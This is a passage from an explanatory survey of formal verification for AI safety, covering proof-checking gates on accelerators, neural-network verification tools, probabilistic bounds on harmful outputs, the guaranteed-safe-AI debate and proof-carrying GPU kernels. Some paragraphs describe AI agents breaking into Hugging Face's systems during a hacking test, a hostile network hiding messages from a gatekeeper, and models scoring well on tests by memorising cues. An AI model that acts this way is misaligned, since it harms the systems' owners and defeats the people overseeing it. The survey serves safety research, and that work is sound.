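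The argument is also about programs for which no proof exists, whereas a gate refuses any job submitted without one. A proof may exist that the operator failed to find. Refusing the job may still be sensible, but the missing certificate is not evidence of a flaw.

A flaw can exist without anyone being able to find it. The gate on the example server recognises the named model by a hash of its weights. If the hash has 256 bits, it can take 2^256 values, and there are vastly more possible sets of weights than that, so other weights with the same hash must exist. The rule that only the named model can load is therefore, strictly speaking, false and cannot be proven. The check is still useful as long as finding a match would take an impossible amount of computing. Digital signatures, which Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme uses, could likewise be forged by a lucky guess. Cryptographers usually prove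 something weaker, such as that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as some problem nobody knows how to solve quickly.

Finally, the argument assumes that the formal machine and the physical chip are the same. A chip has a finite number of states only in a description that leaves out details such as voltage and heat. An attacker who disturbs the voltage can cause a violation that isn't in the list of states. Tegmark and Omohundro list the hardware framework as an unsolved problem. It would have to bound the errors from treating a physical system as a computation.

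*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay that criticises their proposal, asks how anyone could know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof and has no backdoors or manufacturing defects. It gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, where engineers used a verification tool to rule out failures from software bugs but not from a short circuit or a defective transistor. It concludes that guarantees about deployed systems would need intensive, continuous physical inspections. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that a proof only shifts the problem to making sure the model of the world is accurate.

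Both criticisms are weaker against a rule about memory regions than against a claim about human bodies, because engineers design chips to behave like their formal descriptions. Omohundro's reply also includes a more modest argument, independent of Gödel, that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. This engineering judgement gives operators a good reason to design programs with proofs in mind.

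### Static and dynamic compute graphs

Proving properties of a whole program is hard partly because the program could do so many different things. Petrie and Aarne propose checking a compute graph that the developer has declared, which avoids much of this difficulty. A static declaration covers the whole job before it starts. It suits jobs whose sequence of operations doesn't depend on their data, such as a fixed number of inference steps with a dense network, which uses all its weights for every token.

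A simple static graph can't describe a mixture-of-experts model, because the graph has to fix the source, destination and size of every transfer before the prompt is processed. Suppose each of the eight accelerators holds one expert, a part of the network that processes only some tokens. A small calculation called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the two with the highest scores. There are 28 possible pairs, so a prompt of 100 tokens has 28^100, or about 10^145, possible routings in a single layer. The operator can't know which transfers will happen until the router has scored the experts for the prompt's tokens.

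The operator could make the graph static by sending every token to all eight experts and discarding six of the results, but this would quadruple the experts' work. The operator could also give each expert a fixed number of places, leave some of them empty, and drop any tokens that don't fit. A proof about the program avoids both compromises. If none of the eight experts ever writes to the weights, no combination of them does either, so the proof needs eight cases instead of 10^145. The weight rule can therefore be proven even though data-dependent routing rules out a fixed list of operations.

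Dynamic declaration handles routing by having the guarantee processor log each operation only as it happens. Petrie and Aarne consider it unclear how much Rice's theorem matters for accelerator workloads in general, but they say it poses no problem for such a log. The log only has to record what the chip did, not the branches it might have taken. To check the weight rule, the guarantee processor only has to search a finite list for a forbidden write.

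The log cannot guarantee how a program will behave in the future. Pérez-Acle shows that, for a rule of the form "never do this", monitoring a program will reveal any violation that occurs, but not every safe program can be confirmed safe from a finite record. The guarantee processor could compensate by checking each declared write before allowing it, because a single write is enough to break the weight rule. Data-flow rules are harder to enforce this way. If an earlier customer's prompt determines which branch the program takes, that choice can leak information even though the log shows no transfer of data.

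Declarations also have to be true. If people trust the accelerator to follow its instructions, the guarantee processor can treat the kernels it receives as the record of what ran. Otherwise, it has to recompute samples of the results. Petrie and Aarne warn that recomputation would be difficult if hidden state inside the accelerator affected the results. They also warn that badly timed checks could create vulnerabilities. For example, a host might change a kernel's output address between the check and the launch.

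Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping declarations simple by using a library of standard operations, each with a stated input and output format. The library could be fairly small because accelerators are specialised. Google's TPUs, for instance, mainly support tensor operations (calculations on large arrays of numbers), arithmetic and a few functions such as exponentials.

### Frameworks with restricted operations

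Designers could also limit what developers can request. In Petrie and Aarne's framework-based approach, the hardware accepts work only through a fixed set of commands. The framework might require a static graph, which would rule out data-dependent loops. It might also require developers to specify the model's dimensions, which would make its size and number of layers trivial to verify.

A framework for the example server might have one command to load the named model and another to answer a prompt. If neither command can change the weights after loading, no job can. The designers would have to prove this once for the framework, so operators wouldn't need a new proof for each job.

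A framework for general AI work would be harder to restrict. Matrix multiplication, addition and copying are most of what a basic training step needs, so leaving out the optimizer wouldn't prevent training. The framework would also have to control where results go and how long they stay there. Petrie and Aarne add that developers would have to change how they work. Adapting PyTorch might be easier than building a new framework, but PyTorch wasn't originally designed to be secure and its code might contain vulnerabilities.

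Restrictions also exclude harmless work. Pérez-Acle tested some very crude rules on every possible toy machine with three, four or five states. One rule admitted only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere, even in parts that would never run. It never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9 percent at three states to 47.3 percent at five. A confidentiality rule that banned all publishing admitted 35.3 percent of the compliant machines at three states and 10.9 percent at five. A framework's designers could choose more permissive rules, but each would need its own proof.

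None of the properties on the ladder refers to harm. *Provably Safe AI* imagines avionics software with a checked proof that nobody can fly the plane into a building. Someone still has to establish that the formal specification captures what people mean by that. The table compares the six properties on this point and on what each requires. Proving any of them also depends on the checker and on an accurate formal description of the chip.

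| Property | When a gate can check it | What else people must trust | What it means for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Before the run, kernel by kernel | The compiler, unless the proof covers the final binary | Removes a common opening for attackers; permits any model |
| Termination | Before the run, if answers have a maximum length | The host software that enforces the maximum | Prevents endless jobs; has little bearing on harm |
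| Upper bound on operations | Before the run if data sizes have limits; otherwise by a running count | The declared sizes or the counter | Limits the scale of a job, a rough proxy for a model's capabilities |
| Memory regions written | Code before the run; addresses at every launch | The record of where the weights are; control over copies from the host | Keeps the named model unchanged; its answers could still be harmful |
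| Data flow | Before the run; a log can miss leaks through branches | The list of channels by which data can leave, including timing | Can rule out hidden learning and leaks between customers |
| Conformity to a declared architecture | Before the run with a static graph; during it with a dynamic one | The algebraic identities; the match between the graph and what runs | Identifies the type of model; its behaviour depends on the weights |

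## Which properties of a model's behaviour can be proven

A job can have every property on the ladder and still produce a harmful answer. On the example server, a proof might establish that the job loads the named model, never changes its weights and computes exactly the declared graph. If that model answers questions about making nerve agents, the job will too, and the proof will still be valid. A proof about the model's behaviour has to account for what the weights do.

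Researchers who verify neural networks usually state such properties in one form:

*for every input x in X, f(x) lies in Y*

Here f is the network with its weights fixed, X is a set of inputs, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs that describe the situation in the air and five outputs that score the possible advisories. X can be a range of values for each input, and Y the set of scores that meet some condition. For an image classifier, X often contains every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph, and Y contains the outputs that name the right object. Researchers call this property local robustness.

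### Bounds by hand

The simplest proofs start with a range for each input and calculate a range that contains every value each neuron can take. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, both between 0 and 1, and one of its neurons computes relu(2a − b). The function relu replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Since 2a lies between 0 and 2, and −b lies between −1 and 0, their sum lies between −1 and 2. After relu, the result lies between 0 and 2. These few steps cover infinitely many inputs, and the bounds are exact because the neuron outputs 2 when a = 1 and b = 0, and outputs 0 when a = 0.

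Now suppose the next layer computes

*y = relu(2a − b) − 2a*

Both terms lie between 0 and 2, so the interval method gives a range of −2 to 2 for y. In fact, y is never positive, because relu(2a − b) can't exceed 2a. The method misses this because it treats the two terms as independent, though both depend on a. For y to reach 2, a would have to be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this kind can make stupid mistakes because they overestimate the range so severely, though it adds that they work well in practice. Overestimating the range can prevent a proof of a true property, but it can't produce a proof of a false one.

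A better method keeps the formula instead of just the range. When z lies between −1 and 2, relu(z) never rises above the straight line (2/3)(z + 1). Putting 2a − b in place of z gives

*y ≤ (2/3)(2a − b + 1) − 2a = (2/3)(1 − a − b) ≤ 2/3*

The bound has dropped from 2 to 2/3, which is still too high to show that y is never positive. The last step is to split the problem into two cases. If 2a − b is at least 0, relu leaves it unchanged and y = −b. Otherwise relu gives 0 and y = −2a. Neither can be positive, which completes the proof. But each neuron that needs splitting can double the number of cases, so 100 such neurons could require 2^100 cases. Verification tools therefore tighten the straight-line bounds to split as few neurons as possible.

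### How far the tools reach

The best tools still combine these two techniques, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The annual competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, and a year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and refuted another 1,182 by finding an input that violated each one.

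The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It appeared in only 18 problems, the easiest of which let only one pixel vary. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation. The α,β-CROWN team therefore kept the two vision transformers it contributed shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters each. They classify about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The tools had to prove that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range would not change the classification. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, more than five million times as many as either transformer.

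The difficulty of a proof depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of parameters. Some image generators in the competition have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a tool can divide the input set into small boxes and check each one separately. This approach doesn't work for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens.

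Research on transformers continues. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) seeks tight bounds for softmax, the function transformers use to turn scores into proportions. But *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes an urgent need for principled ways to verify language models. Omohundro, who wants proofs for almost everything else, has agreed that bounding methods are unlikely to be practical for transformers of current interest.

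One set of problems in the competition does involve language. It has two classifiers, one that recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human and one that deals with medical queries. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers reword a sentence in many ways and draw a box around the resulting lists. The tools then try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof covers the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that produces the numbers. A new rewording could also produce a list outside the box.

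Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this limits what the networks can do. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel. It classified 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0 percent would still be classified correctly after any such change. When the developers trained the same design to withstand changes four times as large, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Even on networks trained to be easier to verify, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

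A gate also couldn't rely on a tool's verdict alone. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Rounding also means that a result close to the boundary may not hold on a real chip. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof with every claim that a property holds. A gate could then rely even on a tool like Vibecheck, the runner-up, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

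### Averages and probabilities

A property that doesn't hold for every input may still hold for most of them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves lower bounds on the average accuracy of single-layer transformers that pick out the largest number in a short list. Running the model on every possible list would prove its accuracy, but with four numbers from 0 to 63, that would take 64^4, or about 17 million, runs. The method shortens the work by using an explanation of how the weights solve the task. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a verifier program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof.

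The obstacle to proving properties of larger models is that every explanation leaves part of the network's arithmetic unexplained. The proof must hold even if all the resulting errors push in the worst possible direction at once. *Compact Proofs* identifies the accumulation of these errors as a key problem, and the models it studies lack several components that ordinary language models have.

An average also depends on a stated distribution of inputs. A model might refuse 99.9 percent of dangerous requests drawn at random from some collection, but an attacker can keep searching until he finds one of the other 0.1 percent, and then reuse it.

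Language models usually choose each token at random from a set of weighted options, so even a single prompt can lead to many answers. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability p that one fixed prompt leads to a harmful answer. A classical method is to sample n answers and count the harmful ones. If there are none, then with confidence 1 − α,

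*p ≤ 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)*

For 99 percent confidence, α is 0.01. A thousand harmless answers then show that p is at most about 0.5 percent. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need about 5.3 million harmless answers, all to the same prompt. The result also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. In one example, the researchers observed no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

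Nazeri and colleagues also developed a method that gives a lower bound with no statistical uncertainty. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Their algorithm searches for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities. If it finds two with probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001, p must be at least 0.0004. A lower bound can help show that a model is dangerous, but a gate would need an upper bound. To get one with the same certainty, the search would have to find harmless answers that together made up nearly all of the probability. This is rarely practical for long answers because they can vary in so many ways.

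### The missing specification

Even a tool that could verify the largest language models would need a formal definition of Y, and nobody has one for "does not help build a weapon". Because writing out the full set of harmful answers isn't feasible, Nazeri and colleagues leave the judgement to an oracle, which can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The guarantee then covers only what the oracle would flag. If the oracle is a list of banned words, a model could satisfy the specification and still describe the weapon in other words.

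Language is vague, and whether an answer is harmful also depends partly on events after the model has produced it, which no definition of Y in terms of the text alone can include. The same paragraph of chemistry may help a student with an exam and an attacker with a bomb, and an attacker can split a dangerous question into ten harmless ones. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, by Andrew Dickson, makes a similar point about misinformation. Whoever writes a specification can't know whether the recipient will post an answer on social media, put it in a political speech or send it to a stranger, and even a true statement or a real photograph can mislead people out of context.

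Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits. Part of the argument is that even simplified forms of what Young calls semantic self-verification are NP-complete. Unlike Rice's theorem, this result does not rule out a general method, but no known method is fast in every case. A proof for a particular system may still be easy to find.

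Specifying what is allowed is much easier. If Y is a list of 1,000 approved answers, a few lines of ordinary code can compare each output with the list and block anything else. The proof is then about that code, so the network can be any size and nobody has to understand how it works. Omohundro takes this approach to DNA synthesis. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. He says he and Tegmark never proposed a machine that would work out which sequences are safe for humans. A list of 1,000 approved answers might be enough for a bank's customer service, but it would remove most of a general assistant's value.

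### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dickson's essay argues against Tegmark and Omohundro and against *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks an AI system's outputs against both. Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. He notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed and cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would not have removed the rest.

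He thinks the models needed for the most serious threats are far out of reach. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He adds that nobody could measure a body precisely enough to start such a simulation. AI may help find proofs, but he sees little evidence that it will soon supply the missing science.

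Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model of the world can be useful without being precise. It has to be a sound overapproximation, which means that it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps for much that couldn't. The interval method works the same way. To rule out infection by a virus without simulating a body, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, it can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Agustin Martinez Suñe adds that the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, as Dickson assumes it does.

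These replies address Dickson's demand for exact simulation, but they leave open whether a sound model can be tight enough to be useful, since a model that allows for everything is sound but proves nothing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, dismissed the idea that useful sound models are feasible and called the programme "vaporware". He also complained that its advocates cite narrow, well-understood domains to show that it is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI to show that it is important. Another participant in the discussion asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A defender replied that the main paper was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way to test the ideas, but conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations yet.

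Ammann recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well, but she doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. In a grid, engineers can also install a simple, verified backup controller. The proof then only has to show that the backup will always take over while it can still bring the grid back to a safe state. No similar backup can recall a chatbot's dangerous answer once a user has read it. Language models are a large part of what AI accelerators run, so Ammann's doubt about chatbots matters more for a gate than the argument about viruses does.

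### Verified code in place of networks

Tegmark and Omohundro propose replacing networks with proven code, partly because networks are hard to verify. This works well for tasks that have an exact specification. A program that sorts a list has to return the same items in order, and a checker can confirm a proof that it always will. But no exact specification defines a good translation or a helpful answer to a customer. People use networks for these tasks because nobody knew how to write down the rules. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but says it can't replace work on AI safety, and that verified tools wouldn't be a competitive substitute for general AI.

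Omohundro proposes leaving the network in place and putting a gatekeeper between it and the world. The network submits a solution with a proof that it meets a specification, and the gatekeeper passes the solution on only if it can verify the proof. A hostile network might still hide a message in its choice among several valid solutions, so Ammann would also require a proof that the solution is the only valid one. The network could then only give that solution or decline, which limits it to communicating at most one bit.

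The network that writes the programs is itself a large AI workload, and nobody can prove that its outputs are harmless. The gate on the accelerator could instead require proof that everything the network produces goes to the gatekeeper and nowhere else. This data-flow property concerns the surrounding program, so the size of the network makes little difference to the proof.

### What a test score can certify

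The claim "this model scored s on test T" has the exactness that "this model is safe" lacks. If T has n questions and a fixed rule for marking them, the score is

*s = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n*

where mᵢ is the mark for the model's answer to question i. With the weights, the settings and any random numbers fixed, anyone who can run the model can confirm the result, and cryptographic methods of the kind surveyed in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) can provide evidence without a rerun. A gate could then refuse any model whose hash doesn't appear on a certificate with a high enough score.

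Such a certificate would stop an operator from inventing a score or from testing one model and running another. It wouldn't show how the model behaves on other questions. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* cites research in which high-scoring models relied on superficial memorisation of cues in the test. An operator who knew the questions could also train a model to answer them correctly. A regulator could make this harder by keeping the questions secret. Publishing their hash in advance would let the regulator prove later that nobody had changed them.

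If the regulator also drew the questions at random from a much larger collection, the score would support a limited claim about the whole collection. Suppose a model gave no harmful answers to 1,000 such questions. The regulator could then be 99 percent confident that the model would give harmful answers to at most about 0.5 percent of the collection. This guarantee would not cover questions outside the collection, which users would be free to ask.

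### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for instance by running commands on a computer. The properties of programs on the ladder would not have prevented the attack, because the agents could have carried it out with memory-safe kernels, unchanged weights and exactly the declared architecture.

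Choosing a property of the model's behaviour to prove would have been hard. "Never writes code that attacks a computer" would have ruled out the test itself, which was meant to measure that skill. "Never attacks a computer outside the test" is closer to what people wanted, but a model that sees only text may have no reliable way to tell which computers are outside. "Attack" is also hard to define. A supporter of proof-carrying code explains the problem in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Programmers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of ordinary requests, they would have to describe every system the program might reach, including its undiscovered bugs.

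The best candidate is a rule about the machines around the model: no data may leave the test computers except to addresses on a stated list. The rule is exact, and it applies whatever anyone intends and however clever the agents are. It would have ruled out the break-in if Hugging Face's systems were not on the list and the agents couldn't reach them through a listed service. But the accelerators only produce tokens, and software on the host turns those tokens into commands and network traffic. A gate that examined only kernels and weights therefore could not have enforced the rule. The proof would also have to cover the host software and the network equipment.

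Proofs could also protect the systems an AI might attack. Omohundro says his main concern is protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI, and Ammann thinks securing critical software would be valuable even if the methods never extended to physical systems. A server proven to meet its specification would resist any attack that relied on a bug in the code the proof covered. It would still admit an agent that had obtained a valid password, unless the specification included a way to tell the agent from the password's owner.

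## Proof-carrying code for accelerator programs

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that GPUs run only proof-carrying code, a technique developed in the 1990s for ordinary computers. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee described how a kernel, the core of an operating system, could determine with certainty that a program from an untrusted source was safe to run. The program comes with a proof of its safety, so the kernel needs no signature or outside authority.

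### How the method works

The machine's owner, called the consumer, first publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the memory a program may read and write. This policy is the specification, S. Whoever writes the program, called the producer, must then prove a logical formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.

A fixed procedure computes the verification condition from the code, one instruction at a time. Each read or write adds a requirement that the policy permit the address. Each branch adds an assumption about the result of its test, because the instructions that follow run only when the test has that result. For a loop, the producer must state an invariant, a fact that is true at the start of every pass. The condition then requires that the invariant be true at the start of the first pass and that each pass preserve it.

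The producer attaches the proof to the program. When the program arrives, the consumer recomputes the condition from the code it received, and the checker confirms that the proof establishes exactly that condition. The program can then run without further safety checks. A blog post, *review proof carrying code* (2020), lists the stages as certification, validation and execution. Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic, which they wrote in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor.

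Tampering can't get an unsafe program past the checker, provided that the logic is sound and the procedure that computes verification conditions describes the machine's instructions correctly. If someone alters the code in transit, the consumer computes a different verification condition, and the original proof normally fails. If the proof still works, the altered program also obeys the policy. If someone alters the proof, the checker rejects it unless it is still a valid proof of the same condition. Altering both doesn't help an attacker either, because an unsafe program has a false verification condition, which has no valid proof.

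The proof guarantees only that the program meets the policy. If an attacker replaced a program that adds two lists with one that subtracts them and attached a valid proof of memory safety, the consumer would run it.

### A kernel with 24 threads too many

Suppose a kernel adds two lists of 1,000 numbers and writes the sums to a third. The host launches it as 4 blocks of 256 threads, which makes 1,024 threads. Thread t of block b handles position

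*i = 256b + t, where 0 ≤ b ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ t ≤ 255*

The valid positions run from 0 to 999. If every thread reads and writes at its own position, the verification condition is that, for every b and t in these ranges,

*0 ≤ 256b + t < 1,000*

This is false, because b = 3 and t = 232 give 1,000. The last 24 threads of the last block would write past the end of the third list. With four-byte numbers, they would overwrite the next 96 bytes of memory, which might hold some of a model's weights.

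The usual remedy is a guard that lets a thread proceed only if i is less than 1,000. The reads and writes now come after a branch, so the condition gains an assumption:

*if 256b + t < 1,000, then 0 ≤ 256b + t < 1,000*

The upper bound is the assumption itself, and the lower bound follows because b and t are never negative. These two steps complete the proof, which covers all 1,024 threads and any numbers in the lists.

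A parallel program also needs a proof that its threads don't interfere. A data race occurs when two threads access the same location, at least one of them writes, and nothing determines which goes first. To rule out two threads writing to one position, the producer proves that

*if 256b + t = 256b′ + t′, then b = b′ and t = t′*

This is true because dividing a position by 256 gives b as the quotient and t as the remainder. VerCors, a verification tool for parallel programs, expresses the same idea through permissions. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) explains that a thread needs a permission of 1 to write to a location and any fraction above 0 to read it, and that the permissions for one location cannot total more than 1. Many threads can therefore read the input lists at the same time, but only one can write each sum.

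The lower bound on i can fail in very large launches. Programs often store positions as signed 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2^31 − 1. In a launch with more than 2^31 threads, the later positions would wrap around to negative numbers. A negative number passes the guard, so those threads would access memory before the start of the lists. Four blocks of 256 threads are far too few for this to happen, but a proof for launches of any size would have to account for it.

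Tests can easily miss out-of-bounds reads. In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) ran a kernel in which 64 threads read from an array of 48 elements. On three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, the 16 out-of-bounds reads returned zeros and nothing crashed. NVIDIA doesn't document this behaviour, so future chips might behave differently.

### What researchers have proven about kernels

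GPUVerify, a tool from 2012, converts the parallel program into a sequential one and checks it for data races. It also checks whether some threads reach a barrier, a point where threads wait for each other, while others never do. According to *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026), it doesn't check by default whether accesses stay inside their arrays. In the vector example without a guard, every thread writes to a different address, so a check for races alone would find nothing wrong.

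Verification tools of this kind usually need a programmer to annotate the code with permissions and invariants. ProofWright has a language model write the annotations and VerCors check the result. The team tested it on Level 1 of KernelBench, a set of 100 fairly simple PyTorch programs for which an AI system must write fast CUDA kernels. ProofWright proved 74 percent of the AI-written kernels free of memory errors and data races. It could prove that a kernel computed the right function for only 14 percent. One kernel that had passed its tests contained a race that appeared only when the input length wasn't a multiple of 4.

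KernelArmor, by NVIDIA and Stanford researchers including some of the ProofWright team, raised the first figure to 89 percent on the same kernels. It did much worse on 740 programs the team collected, which contain 1,370 kernels with modern features such as asynchronous copies and tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small matrices in one instruction. KernelArmor proved 84 of these programs safe (11.4 percent), reported potential bugs in 582 and left 74 undecided. ProofWright supported none of the 1,370 kernels.

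Most of the potential bugs would never appear in ordinary use. Integer overflow accounted for 53 percent of them, and one such overflow required a batch of 65,536 inputs with 32,768 channels each. The specification for a gate on the example server could state the largest sizes the named model would ever need, which would probably eliminate many of these cases. KernelArmor proved 25 of 28 programs in a collection of optimized kernels for tasks such as attention and convolution, but only 48 of 648 generated for KernelBench, so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of programs.

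Memory safety says nothing about whether a kernel computes the right answer. Driscoll and colleagues built Volta to check whether an optimized kernel computes the same function as a simple reference kernel. Volta runs both with symbols in place of numbers, which produces a formula for each output, and then decides whether the formulas are equal. Take softmax, applied to scores x₁ to xₙ. The simple version divides e^xᵢ by the sum of all such terms. The version in FlashAttention, a widely used fast algorithm, first subtracts the largest score, M:

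*e^(xᵢ − M) / (e^(x₁ − M) + … + e^(xₙ − M)) = e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + … + e^xₙ)*

The two sides are equal because e^(−M) cancels from the numerator and denominator. Volta has to find the equality even though FlashAttention updates M and the sum as it runs.

Threads can run in an enormous number of orders, but Volta tries only one. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if this order reveals no race or deadlock, every other order gives the same formulas, and the key step of their proof is machine-checked. Volta succeeded in all 26 of its comparisons of race-free kernels, which included matrix multiplications, convolutions and attention, although a few comparisons paired a kernel with itself. It also rejected three kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial because they contained races.

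Volta compares corresponding blocks of threads, and in these comparisons the team checked only the first block of each kernel. All 24 stray threads in the vector example are in the last block, so this check would miss them. Volta could check the other blocks one by one. It can't handle kernels whose branches depend on the data, such as those that choose experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

### From kernels to whole programs

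A job launches many kernels, and proofs about each of them don't show that together they run the declared model. TrainVerify, the tool mentioned earlier that compares a distributed training plan with the original model, addresses this higher level. Suppose a plan divides a batch of 64 training examples among eight accelerators. On a single device, the update would use the average of the 64 gradients, g₁ to g₆₄. In the distributed plan, each accelerator averages its own eight, which gives h₁ to h₈, and the accelerators then average the results:

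*(h₁ + … + h₈) / 8 = (g₁ + … + g₆₄) / 64*

If an engineer forgets the division by 8 on the left, training still runs, but with gradients eight times too large. Comparing the two plans algebraically reveals the mistake before anyone spends money on the run.

The identity holds for gradients of any size. TrainVerify relies on this kind of regularity when it shrinks the dimensions of the data, but the regularity needs its own justification. For example, shrinking the vector example from 1,000 elements to 256 would make it fit exactly in a single block of 256 threads, so the missing guard would cause no error.

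Comparing plans assumes that each matrix multiplication is computed correctly, so the operator would still need proofs about the kernels that carry it out. Plans and kernels are beginning to merge, because engineers now fuse many operations into one kernel to avoid moving data in and out of memory. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) examined three versions of a kernel that combines two matrix multiplications and an activation function from a standard transformer layer, along with three "mega-kernels", which put a whole model into a single launch. It found four previously unreported problems, two of them clear bugs. It used testing to find them because such kernels are extremely hard to verify directly.

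RESOLVE therefore combines tests with proofs. It first checks that a kernel gives identical results when its threads run with different delays. An AI agent then rewrites the kernel with as little parallelism as possible, and RESOLVE accepts the rewrite only if it reproduces the original's output bit for bit in every test. The agent does the same for a trusted reference kernel. Finally, it translates both into Kuiper, a language for verified GPU programs, and proves that they meet the same mathematical specification.

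The team paired each of the 100 KernelBench Level 1 problems with an AI-written kernel. Fifteen matched their references exactly in testing and needed no proof. The team took 14 of the rest through the whole process, and the agents completed proofs for 11. Two of the three failures used instructions that Kuiper didn't yet support, and the third replaced an exponential with a polynomial approximation.

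### From the proof to the chip

Necula and Lee's consumer checks the same machine code that it then runs. None of the GPU tools does this. NVIDIA documents its PTX assembly language but says little about SASS, the binary code that its GPUs execute, and SASS changes from one chip architecture to the next. To compute a verification condition from SASS, the checker would need an exact description of every instruction. An outsider could try to work out these descriptions by experiment, but a reliable one would have to come from NVIDIA. NVIDIA also ships important libraries, including cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, as binaries without source code or PTX. When a program calls cuBLAS, KernelArmor checks that the program gives it suitable memory and assumes that the library behaves correctly.

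*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) applies proofs to source code. Its system translates a PyTorch program and a CUDA kernel into Lean, a language for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and an AI system proves that the two are equivalent. The table shows how far each project's proofs are from the running binary.

| Tool | What the proof is about | How it treats numbers | What links the proof to the binary |
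|---|---|---|---|
| KernelArmor (Chatterjee and colleagues) | CUDA source after automatic preprocessing | Leaves the accuracy of results aside | Trust in the preprocessor and all later compilers |
| The Lean system of Browne and colleagues | A sequential translation of the CUDA source | 32-bit arithmetic with rounding | Trust in the translator and all later compilers |
| Volta (Driscoll and colleagues) | PTX | Exact real numbers | Trust in the final step from PTX to binary |
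| RESOLVE (Vedadi Gargary and colleagues) | A simplified kernel in Kuiper | Exact real numbers | Tests that compare outputs bit for bit |

A manufacturer could narrow these gaps by proving its compiler correct once, or by having the compiler produce, for each program, a proof that the binary does the same thing as the source. RESOLVE uses tests instead, which work well against honest mistakes but would be poor protection against a determined operator. A kernel could behave correctly on every input except one with a secret value, and random tests would almost certainly never try that value.

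What a proof guarantees depends on how it treats numbers. In exact arithmetic, the simple and FlashAttention versions of softmax are identical. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the largest finite number is about 3.4 × 10^38. Since e^100 is about 2.7 × 10^43, a single score of 100 makes the simple version divide infinity by infinity, while the FlashAttention version gives a sensible answer. A proof over the real numbers does not capture this difference. But a checker that required identical bits would reject most useful optimizations, since they usually change the order of additions and hence the rounding.

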